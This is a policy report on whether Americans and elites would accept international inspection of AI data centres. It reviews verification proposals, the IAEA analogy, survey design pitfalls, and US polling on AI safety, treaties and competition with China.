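# Public and Elite Opinion on International Inspection of National AI Programs

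## What would accepting AI inspection involve, and how is opinion measured?

International inspection of artificial intelligence (AI) would mean letting people from outside a country check that its government and companies are keeping an agreement about AI. The inspectors might work for an agency that many states run together, or for a rival government. Such inspectors already visit nuclear and chemical plants, and many plans for AI borrow from their practice. It is hard to tell whether voters, legislators and officials would accept similar visits to data centres (the warehouses of computer chips on which companies train and run AI). The main reason is that pollsters have seldom asked people about foreign inspectors in their own country, and have usually asked about milder measures instead.

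### Why an agreement might need inspectors

The case for inspectors rests on mistrust between states. If the United States and China agreed not to train AI systems above a certain size, each would want the other to comply, but each might gain by cheating. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI work unless they can check on everyone else, because limiting it alone could put them behind. Such checking is called verification, and it includes declarations, monitoring equipment and intelligence as well as inspectors. On-site inspection is the part of verification in which outsiders visit a facility to see whether a state is keeping its word.

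Many AI agreements can work without inspection. In September 2026, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), and they can exchange warnings without inspecting each other's data centres. A cap on training is harder to check because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Telling those two uses apart is the first task in the monitoring plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

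### What inspectors would ask to see

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans, have drafted a treaty that is among the more demanding proposals. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some models released by 2025 had already exceeded that upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly four times as much computation to train. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect firms far smaller than Google. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The plan also includes staff interviews, protection for whistleblowers, and challenge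 inspections, which are visits prompted by another party's suspicions about a site.

What an inspector needs depends on whether the host has reported the activity. Baker and colleagues separate *declared* computing, which a state or company reports itself, from *undeclared* computing. For a declared data centre, inspectors would want to know which models, data and code the operator used, and to confirm that the records are true and that the safety test results belong to the model in question. For undeclared computing, they would compare a known data centre's total activity with what its owner reported, and look for data centres that nobody reported. A chip inventory helps with both tasks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to keep that inventory accurate, in which inspectors install their own cameras, aimed at the chips, and both sides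 jointly monitor the gates through which equipment enters and leaves. It cites an inspection protocol from START, the US–Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, as a precedent for monitoring the gates, and rates that monitoring as feasible within two years.

Much of this checking could eventually happen without visitors. Baker and colleagues list six layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect that the chip and device methods could be evaded until research makes substantial progress, while the methods that rely on people could start with little preparation. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also describes approaches of varying maturity. An agreement signed soon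 would therefore probably rely on interviews and visits, the methods most likely to provoke the sovereignty objection (the argument that no outside body should have authority over, or access to, what happens inside a nation's borders).

Another practical worry, largely unrelated to national pride, is that a person who can confirm how a company trained its model may be able to steal the model or the data and code behind it. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan.

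### Five proposals that polls run together

Headlines about public support for "AI regulation" or "global rules" can refer to at least five different proposals. The table orders them by how much a country would have to give up. Its questions are invented examples of what a pollster would have to ask to measure support for each proposal.

| Proposal | What the country gives up | A question that would measure support |
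|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Nothing to outsiders; its own legislature can repeal the rules | Should our government require safety tests before a company releases a powerful AI model? |
| International cooperation | Some information | Should our government share AI testing methods with other governments? |
| International oversight body | Some of its say over the rules | Should an international agency set safety standards for AI? |
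| Treaty with limits | The freedom to build certain systems | Should our country sign a treaty that bans the most powerful AI systems? |
| Inspectors on its own soil | Control over who enters its facilities, and some secrecy | Should our government let foreign inspectors into AI data centres in this country? |

In real plans, domestic regulation can also involve inspectors, and an international body may inspect nothing. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a scheme in which a country's own regulators might eventually visit its data centres to confirm that nobody has tampered with the chips. A respondent who approves of "inspections" may therefore be picturing an inspector from their own government. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, propose an international organisation that would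 set standards, help states apply them, and possibly monitor compliance. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July 2026 with 29 countries, is even further from enforcing rules. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes China's pitch to the developing world as a way to share AI.

The order is only approximate at the top. A country with no large AI companies would lose little from a cap on training but might still resent inspectors, whereas the United States could find the cap harder to accept than the inspections. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American technological lead. Leaders can also agree to limits without inspection. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military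 decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Keeping the five apart also makes some political behaviour look less contradictory. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, in the same week that Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents. A government can consistently refuse an oversight body and still want cooperation, though Roytburg sees a gap between public posture and private diplomacy here and may be right. By November the plan was for a dialogue in Shenzhen on sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asked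 the UN Security Council for considerably more, including systems for governments to verify each other's commitments.

### The "IAEA for AI"

Many survey questions refer to an existing inspection system instead of describing one from scratch. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safeguards for nuclear material and sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting it to weapons. It also promotes nuclear research and helps member states benefit from peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

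By mid-2023 academics, companies, the Pope and the UN Secretary-General had all suggested an AI equivalent of the IAEA. Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would copy the IAEA's functions and grow in five phases. National AI safety institutes would first test new models, then build a network for sharing data and methods. Governments would then agree common safeguards at summits. Next, the agency would begin to monitor compliance, at first by unobtrusive means such as comparing what companies publish with what they promised. Data centre audits and inspections would come last. Someone who likes the idea of an "IAEA for AI" could therefore be endorsing anything from a network of testing institutes to foreign inspections of data centres. Belfield points out that the first IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and 178 of the UN's 193 member states now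 belong to the IAEA.

Belfield answers three main criticisms of the comparison. The first is that governments do not agree on the danger of AI as they did on nuclear weapons in 1957. He replies that the leading states already accept that AI could threaten national security, and that testing will supply evidence on the rest. The second is that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. He replies that training a frontier model takes enormous, visible and expensive machinery. The third is that the IAEA has failed, to which he replies that most assessments rate it a success. His second reply is the most important but also the most open to challenge, because it assumes that frontier AI will keep needing vast concentrations of chips. Belfield admits that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken his case. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation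 Artificial Intelligence Models*, doubt that anyone can copy an existing institution for AI. They would have the UN build norms and consensus and stay out of technical regulation.

The phrase "like the IAEA" in a poll question does not specify how much access inspectors would get, because the agency's access varies by country. The planned US–Saudi nuclear deal would let inspectors in at as little as two hours' notice, but only at sites that Saudi Arabia has declared, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. The deal leaves out the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens inspectors' access. The agency's head nevertheless called the terms "very satisfactory", as Murphy reported in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* (2026). After its war with Israel in 2025, Iran let the IAEA visit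 the Bushehr power plant but not the enrichment sites that mattered most. *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026) found that the two sides still disagreed over access the following June. Respondents who follow the news may think of Iran when they hear the agency's name, while others will never have heard of it.

### How surveys measure opinion

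A standard poll measures opinion as it stands, without telling people about the subject first. The results include opinions people make up on the spot when asked about something they have never considered. A public consultation survey briefs respondents on a proposal, with arguments for and against, before asking for a decision. Its results come closer to what people might think after a debate, though the real debate will not use the briefing's balanced wording. Many voters will instead take an elite cue, meaning they will follow a politician or group they trust.

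In a conjoint experiment, each respondent sees two made-up treaties side by side and picks one. A computer randomly sets each treaty's features, such as who joins, what the penalties are, and whether inspectors visit. Because of this randomization, if people pick treaties with inspectors more or less often than treaties without them, researchers can attribute the difference to inspection. If people choose treaties with inspectors 54% of the time and treaties without them 46% of the time, inspection adds eight percentage points. This does not mean that 54% of the public would accept inspectors, since a person who dislikes both treaties still has to pick one. The average also combines which option people prefer with how strongly they prefer it, so a small group that always rejects inspectors can cancel out a larger group that mildly prefers them.

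Poll results also depend on who answers. In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from the population, and with 1,000 respondents the result should fall within about three percentage points of the true figure 19 times out of 20. That margin covers only chance error, and people who refuse to take part can still skew the result. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers from online panels. Pollsters weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education, but weighting cannot correct for differences they did not measure. If panel members are more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age and education, the result will be skewed towards the views of people who are comfortable with technology, and adding another 10,000 volunteers will not correct the skew.

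Wording can matter more than any of this. Take an invented question: "Should the United States allow inspectors from an international agency to visit AI data centres on American soil?" Suppose that of every 100 people, 35 answer yes, 30 answer no and 35 don't know. (These figures are invented too.)

- **No "don't know" option.** The undecided have to choose, and perhaps 20 of them say yes and 15 say no. The poll now shows 55 to 45 in favour, and a newspaper can report majority support although nobody has changed their mind.
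- **A briefing.** Tell people first that China would admit the same inspectors, and some of the undecided will probably move to yes. Tell them that the team could include Chinese citizens, who might learn American trade secrets, and the movement may go the other way. Both statements could be true of the same treaty.
- **A bundled benefit.** Ask whether the country should join an agency that "shares medical advances from AI and inspects data centres", and 60 people may agree. There is no telling how many of them wanted the medicine and merely tolerated the inspectors.

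The last problem comes from the IAEA comparison, because the IAEA does more than inspect. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons both support members' peaceful use of the technology, and suggests that an AI agreement could attract states in the same way. That is sensible diplomacy, but a poll question that accurately describes such an agency will combine opinion on inspection with opinion on this support.

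Existing AI polls are too inconsistent for readers to correct for all this by comparing them. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) draw on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies and warn that simple differences in terminology can produce vastly different answers. A July 2023 poll they cite gave American voters arguments for national and for international regulation and asked which they preferred. Voters preferred international regulation by 41% to 24%, but the question did not distinguish between an oversight body and inspectors.

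### Why opinion matters to negotiators

Diplomats can negotiate an inspection treaty without consulting voters, but opinion can still affect whether leaders propose one and whether states ratify it. Before talks begin, leaders decide whether the idea is worth the political risk. Baker and colleagues describe American and Chinese policymakers retreating from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind the other country, and a leader who expects voters to share that fear has a further reason not to propose a treaty. Ratification, a state's formal acceptance of a treaty, often requires a vote of the legislature. In the United States it takes two thirds of the Senate, so a determined minority can be enough to block it.

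After that, the treaty has to last. An inspection regime needs renewed consent at every visit, in every budget and after each change of government, and a later leader can withdraw access that an earlier one granted. Dreksler and colleagues argue that AI governance that ignores public opinion risks losing legitimacy and effectiveness. For inspection, the danger is greatest where the evidence of support is a poll that never mentioned inspectors, because opponents of the treaty will certainly bring them up.

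## Do Americans say they would accept international inspection of AI?

In February 2024, 77% of the American voters in one large survey favoured a treaty that would let an international agency inspect countries' biggest AI projects. This is the most direct evidence available, and no pollster appears to have repeated the question. Two polls from mid-2026 found less support, 51% and 55%, for milder steps such as agreeing on safety standards with other countries. Differences in the questions probably explain most of that gap.

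### The treaty that voters read about

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland ran the 2024 survey and gave respondents a briefing and arguments before they decided. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024) report in *Artificial Intelligence* that the opt-in sample had 3,610 registered voters and that experts on each side of the debate had reviewed the text. The researchers put the treaty question to a random two thirds of the sample, about 2,400 people.

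These respondents first read that some AI experts fear large AI programs could escape human control, while others find the fear unrealistic. They also read that more than half of the experts in a recent survey saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing extremely bad outcomes. Under the treaty, member countries would agree on rules for large AI programs, such as a requirement that human operators can always shut them down. An international agency would "monitor and inspect" each country's projects for compliance. Members would have to disclose information about their large AI programs and agree to inspections, and countries outside the treaty would face pressure to do the same. The briefing compared the treaty to existing ones on nuclear and biochemical weapons.

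Respondents then rated one argument on each side. The argument in favour was that an AI problem in one country could easily become a problem for every country, so no country can prevent it alone. The argument against was that a global agency would gain sweeping authority to enter private businesses and inspect their property, which would violate national sovereignty and lead to abuse.

The Program for Public Consultation (2024) found that 76.6% of respondents favoured the treaty and 22.9% opposed it. Support was 71% among Republicans and 84% among Democrats. It was 70% in the most Republican congressional districts and 79% in the most Democratic ones. Kull and colleagues describe the proposed agency as having "intrusive powers". Respondents never saw that phrase, but the argument against the treaty that they were shown expressed much the same idea in stronger words.

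### How firm is the 77%?

Most respondents in both parties backed the treaty even after reading the sovereignty objection, in a version that specifically mentioned inspection. Few polls on AI present the opposing case this fairly. There are still reasons to think support would be lower in a real debate.

Just before respondents decided, the researchers reminded them of the proposal in a single sentence, which described "an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs" and left out both the agency and the inspections. Anyone who had skimmed the earlier page could have voted for regulation without thinking about inspectors.

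Much of the support was also weak. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 67% rated the treaty at 6 or higher, so at least about 10 percentage points of the 77% support came from people who found it just tolerable or worse. The sovereignty argument was convincing to 58% of respondents (62% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats), but only 23% opposed the treaty, so at least a third of the sample found the argument convincing and favoured the treaty anyway. If opponents of a real treaty persuaded half of that group, support would fall to about 59%.

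Majorities in this survey found nearly every argument convincing, so the 58% should worry the treaty's supporters less than it would on its own. Two arguments against a new federal AI agency convinced 51% and 61% of respondents, and the argument for the treaty convinced 85%.

All nine proposals in the survey won support from between 72% and 86% of respondents. Letting the US government audit AI programs that make important decisions about people got 77%, the same as the treaty. Taken literally, this would mean that Americans mind an international inspector no more than one from their own government. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), program director Steven Kull reads the overall pattern as a judgement on AI, calling Americans wary of regulation but "clearly more wary of the unconstrained development and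 use of AI". He may be right, but people who have just read about a danger also tend to approve whatever remedy comes next, particularly when the only alternative offered is to do nothing.

A June 2026 poll suggests how much support for an AI policy depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute, a US group that polls on AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 63% chose the ban when the alternative was no regulation, which 17% chose. Only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, which 66% chose. Voters in the 2024 survey had no milder alternative to the inspection treaty, so the survey doesn't show how the treaty would have fared against American rules enforced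 by American inspectors.

### UN inspectors for weapons

The 2024 survey included a second treaty with inspections, this time of weapons, which are more sensitive than data centres. The treaty would ban lethal autonomous weapons, meaning those that can fire on a target without a human making the decision. Members would disclose how their weapons use AI and let a UN agency inspect the weapons. For this treaty, the researchers repeated the inspection clause in a reminder immediately before respondents answered. Even so, 81% were in favour, including 77% of Republicans.

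The Program for Public Consultation asked the question again between 30 July and 7 August 2025. In the text given in its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the UN agency would still inspect members' weapons, and the reminder still mentions this. Support was 74%, which the program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as a small decline. The 2025 questionnaire did not include the broader treaty on large AI programs.

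A seven-point drop is too large to be due to chance with samples of about 2,400 and 1,200. But it may not reflect a change of opinion, because the first sample was of registered voters and the second of all adults, and the two came from different online panels. The program's other questions offer a rough check, since support should have fallen on all of them if the new sample were simply less supportive of regulating AI.

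| Proposal | All, 2024 to 2025 | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before an AI program goes into use | 81% to 79% | 76% to 84% | 88% to 81% |
| Government audits of AI programs already in use | 77% to 78% | 74% to 82% | 82% to 78% |
| Disclosure of training data to the government | 72% to 74% | 67% to 77% | 81% to 76% |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83% to 80% | 83% to 83% | 85% to 81% |
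| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% to 80% | 83% to 83% | 86% to 78% |
| Treaty against autonomous weapons, with UN inspection | 81% to 74% | 77% to 75% | 85% to 77% |

Support for the treaty fell the most. Among Democrats, support fell for all six proposals. Among Republicans, it rose considerably for the three that give the federal government power to test, audit or question AI companies, which kept the national figures steady. Republican support for the treaty did not rise. A plausible explanation is that a Republican became president in January 2025. People tend to trust the federal government more when their own party runs it, but that would give Republicans no more reason to trust a UN agency. If that is right, support for domestic and international inspectors can move separately, and polls on the first are a poor guide to the second.

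Some of the fall probably comes from the sample. Support for the treaty among independents dropped from 78% to 63%, and in 2025 half of independents had heard little or nothing about concerns over AI. They were also much less likely than Democrats or Republicans to support most of the domestic proposals. A sample that includes unregistered adults is likely to contain more people like this, who pay less attention to politics.

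Neither result measures support for inspection alone, because the treaty also bans a weapon that many people dislike. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (February 2026), a poll for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, found that 79% want a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. That view could account for the 74% support for the treaty even if the inspection clause added none. At most, the results show that a clause about UN inspection of American weapons did not put many people off when it was attached to something they wanted.

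### Whom would Americans trust to run advanced AI?

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the US population (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). They first asked how important it is that someone monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered 6 or higher and 48% gave the maximum. The question gave the US government and a non-profit organisation as examples of a suitable overseer, so the answers are not evidence of support for foreign overseers.

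Sargent and colleagues then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents could pick one of seven answers: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, or none of the above. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who picked an institution, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. The researchers conclude that many Americans trust international bodies to oversee AI effectively, even though most want the United States to lead in the technology.

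Their statistical model shows who leaned towards the multinational option. It predicts each person's choice from their other answers and from their age, income and sex, and it compares every option with "none of the above". For the multinational partnership it takes this form, where "odds" means the probability of choosing the partnership divided by the probability of choosing none of the above:

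ln(odds) = −3.646 + 0.208 × importance of monitoring + 0.162 × importance of US leadership − 0.046 × concern about Chinese leadership + adjustments for age, income and sex

The coefficient of 0.208 means each extra point on the monitoring scale multiplies the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by e^0.208, or about 1.23. All the adjustments are zero for a woman from Generation Z (born 1995 or later) with a household income under $25,000. If she rates monitoring at 10 and the other two items at 8, the right-hand side is −0.638 and her odds are 0.53, so she is about half as likely to choose a partnership as "none of the above". If she rated monitoring at 9, her odds would be 0.43, which is 0.53 divided by 1.23.

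The effect is real, but a person who gives monitoring the highest rating may still be more likely to choose nobody. Background also matters a good deal. A man born between 1965 and 1979, in a household earning $100,000 or more, who gave the same ratings as this woman would have odds of 2.8. The difference between them is as large as the effect of eight extra points on the monitoring scale.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of having no opinion, and how much this supports their conclusion depends on whether that is right. The survey offered no "don't know" option, so many people must have used "none of the above" that way. People who cared more about American leadership in AI were more likely to choose every other answer over this one, as they would be if it mostly attracted the uninterested. But it was also the natural choice for people who trusted nobody on the list.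 People who cared more about monitoring were less likely to choose private firms over "none of the above", which looks like distrust. The answer probably attracted both the uninterested and the distrustful. If the second group is large, the most common reaction to the question was that no institution on offer deserves the job, and an international inspectorate would start out facing that distrust.

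Combining the two partnerships also overstates support for the international option, since a public-private partnership can be entirely American. Neither answer concerns inspection, because to "manage and operate" an AI system is to run it. An American could support a shared AI laboratory run by allied countries and still refuse to let their inspectors into a Microsoft data centre, or could want American companies to keep running their own models with foreign inspectors as a check on them. Sargent and colleagues chose the wording because they expected people to have clearer views about who runs AI than about how to govern it. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it makes the survey weak evidence on inspection.

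Another of their results is less encouraging for an inspection treaty. Each additional point of concern about China leading in AI raised the odds of choosing the US government by a factor of 1.14 and private firms by a factor of 1.11, but had no detectable effect on the odds of choosing the multinational option.

### Polls on cooperation with other countries

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological rivalry, surveyed Americans on how the country should develop AI. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 42% wanted to work with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of the closest allies, and 14% alone. Only 19% of Republicans wanted the country to work alone. These results help counter the claim that Americans reject cooperation on AI, but they concern building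 AI with friendly countries. An inspection treaty would let the United States and its rivals check on each other, and few Americans would count China as a friendly country.

The AI Policy Institute came closer to asking about inspection in its June 2026 poll. It asked whether the United States should work with other countries on "shared safety standards for the most advanced AI systems", which it compared to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety (the full question is in *AI Toplines*, 2026). Respondents read that supporters think AI risks do not stop at borders, and that opponents fear foreign influence over US companies and a slowdown while China carries on without restrictions. Support was 55%, with 26% opposed and 19% not sure. The institute's report lists the result as coordination with "allies", a friendlier term than "other countries", which the question used.

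The international proposal was one of the least popular safety measures in the poll. Mandatory testing before release, also presented with an argument for and against, got 71% support. Neither measure involved foreign inspectors, so including other countries may itself have reduced support, although the argument against the international proposal was also harsher.

A month earlier, Fox News asked a blunter question of a better sample, 1,002 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file. It asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 51% chose coordination and 49% independence, a tie given the three-point margin of error. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently.

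In the AI Policy Institute's poll, Republicans supported shared standards by 49% to 33%, or 60% in favour excluding those who were not sure. In the Fox News poll, 60% of Republicans took the opposite side. Republican opinion is unlikely to have swung that far between mid-May and mid-June, and differences between the samples are unlikely to explain the whole gap. More probably, many Republicans like both the idea of safety standards shared with other countries and the idea of America acting independently, so the result depends on which idea the pollster offers them. The July 2023 poll that Dreksler and colleagues cite asked a similar question and found that voters clearly preferred international to national regulation, which shows how widely the answers can vary.

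The closest result on a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans, again comes from the AI Policy Institute. In its June 2026 poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them. Respondents were asked to agree or disagree with this statement and were not shown a counterargument. Like the institute's question about a temporary ban, the statement concerned what companies may do and did not mention a treaty. Other recent polls are also limited to domestic policy. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that a majority favored stricter rules even at the risk of losing the country's lead in AI, but the question was about regulation and did not mention inspection.

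### Questions that pollsters have not asked

None of these pollsters asked whether foreign inspectors should be able to enter a data centre in the United States. The 2024 treaty question comes closest, but it had "member nations" agree to inspections without stating that the United States would be one of them. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page that collects survey results on AI policy, lists standard polls alongside several of the program's domestic proposals but none alongside the inspection treaty.

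The most obvious gap in the polling is the nationality of the inspectors. No question mentioned that a team might include Chinese citizens, or that China might inspect American sites directly, as the Soviet Union did from 1988 under the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Nor did anyone test reciprocity by telling some respondents that American inspectors would get the same access to data centres in China. Pollsters have not asked about practical terms either. Respondents might feel differently about a visit with two weeks' notice than about the continuous presence that Scher and colleagues propose, or about inspecting a commercial data centre than about inspecting one that the Pentagon uses.

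Polls on related questions give mixed evidence about whether Americans would accept international inspection. In Gallup's survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety and 48% wanted the government to do it, so Americans might accept inspectors more readily if they saw them as scientists. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 69% supported and 14% opposed a bill to protect AI company employees who report dangers to the US government. Whistleblowers are one way to verify a treaty, but this question was about reports to the US government. The same respondents supported, by 70% to 14%, security rules to keep foreign governments from obtaining American companies' AI technology. Opponents of inspection could reasonably cite that result, because inspectors might leak what they see.

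A pollster could answer much of this question cheaply by splitting one sample into three groups. Each group would read the same proposal for inspecting data centres in the United States, but with different details. One would read that the inspectors come from an international agency, another that some are Chinese, and the third that some are Chinese and that Americans will inspect China's data centres in return.

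## Does American support survive rivalry with China and distrust of the UN?

Most Americans back AI safety measures when the stated downside is slower progress, but they split almost evenly when it is falling behind other countries. Opponents of an inspection treaty would therefore talk about China, and would probably add that neither Beijing nor the United Nations deserves America's trust. The polls below cover how Americans weigh safety against the AI race and whom they trust, but none included a question about foreign inspectors, so any conclusions about inspection are inferences.

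### How much Americans care about leading

In June 2026, 43% of American adults considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% called it not too important or not at all important. The share answering extremely or very important was higher among Republicans (54%) than Democrats (34%), and higher among people aged 65 and over (56%) than adults under 30 (26%).

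In a September poll of 2,140 adults drawn from a probability panel, a similar share, about eight in ten, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. Democrats and Republicans agreed about human control but not about competing with other countries, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats.

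Respondents in both polls rated each goal separately, so a person could call safety and leadership equally vital. The polls show that leadership has fewer strong supporters than safety, but not which goal people would give up if they had to choose.

Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead in AI and 12% think the United States is, with a third unsure. Democrats (43%) were more likely than Republicans (30%) to think China leads. This belief could matter for a treaty, because a cap on training holds back whichever country is ahead. People who think China leads have a selfish reason to want both countries capped, as long as they expect China to comply.

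### Slowing down and falling behind

Most Americans favor caution when a question mentions delay but no rival. In September 2026, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Respondents also chose among four options for the pace of development by AI companies in the United States. Of these respondents, 30% wanted companies to stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down, so at most 23% chose the other two options. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

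Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for the American news outlet Politico between 13 and 15 September. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. That figure combines the 17% who thought it almost certain, the 20% who called the risk significant and the 26% who called it moderate (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026).

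Yet only 43% found it acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries if safer AI required it, while 37% would run the risk to keep the American lead. These figures come from *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, and they fit Politico's own description of a split public. At least 20% of respondents must have seen a moderate or greater risk of human extinction without finding it acceptable to fall behind.

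An earlier Fox News poll, from late 2025, seems to contradict this, since about eight in ten voters favored caution over speed. Much of the difference comes from the answer options the polls offered.

| | Fox News, late 2025 | Politico poll, as Sputnik reports it |
|---|---|---|
| The safety option | A careful approach to developing AI, to manage potential risks to the US | Accepting that the US falls behind other countries, if safer AI requires it |
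| The competition option | Rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China | Accepting the risk, to keep the US lead |
| Chose safety | About 80% | 43% |
| Chose competition | About 20% | 37% |
| Chose neither | Almost nobody | 20% |

The Fox News question mentions no downside to the careful option, so a voter can choose it while assuming that a careful America would stay ahead anyway. The Politico question rules out that assumption by stating the loss. A fifth of people were undecided on the Politico question, but even excluding them, safety gets only 54%, far below 80%. The polls also used different samples and were taken most of a year apart, though the warnings about AI during 2026 should have made people more cautious.

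A third question supports this explanation. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute told voters that some leaders wanted to help American companies "stay ahead of foreign competitors", while some officials worried about dangerous models. Voters preferred a focus on safety review by 69% to 19%, or 78% to 22% without the undecided, which is close to the Fox News result. Foreign competitors appeared only in the introduction, and the safety option included no warning that America would lose ground.

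Change Research's results are harder to reconcile with the other findings. Its April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters mentioned losing the lead to China, and a majority still chose stricter rules. More Republicans supported them than opposed them. One possible reason is that the firm described the loss as potential, so voters could discount it. Another is that "stricter rules" sounds familiar and moderate, whereas "falling behind" describes a defeat. In the firm's March 2025 survey, a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development. People want both stricter rules and an American lead, and small changes in a question can decide which they put first.

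### What happens when the same people hear about China

Results can differ between polls because of their samples and dates as well as their wording. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project associated with former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, avoided this problem by asking the same people twice. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States, and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% still wanted limits, and 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible.

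A single argument thus reduced support for limits by 16 points but did not make speed the more popular choice. The true effect could be smaller, because people who are asked the same question again right after hearing an argument may guess that the pollster expects a new answer. It could also be larger in a real campaign, where people would hear the argument many times.

Those 16 points come from a question about American policy alone, whereas the inspection treaty that 77% favoured in the 2024 survey would also limit China. Subtracting the 16 points from the 77%, which leaves 61%, therefore gives only a rough guess. A voter who refuses to slow down while China races ahead might agree to slow down if China did too. That would weaken the China argument considerably, but only if the voter believes that China would comply.

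### Where the parties differ

Democratic and Republican voters agree more about the danger of AI than about what to do about it. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Harris voters favored pausing development over continuing it, by 58% to 28%. Trump voters were almost evenly split, at 44% to 40% (Landymore 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Politico, quoted by Goddard, singled out Trump voters as keen to maintain a lead over other countries.

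Bringing in other countries does not always divide the parties this much. When the AI Policy Institute asked about shared international safety standards, 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were in favour. With only about 350 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. Independents were the most favourable, with 60% in favour and 16% opposed. Republicans and Democrats did take opposite sides on the blunter Fox News (2026) question, and independents were evenly split. In the same poll, however, 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats put protecting the public ahead of innovation.

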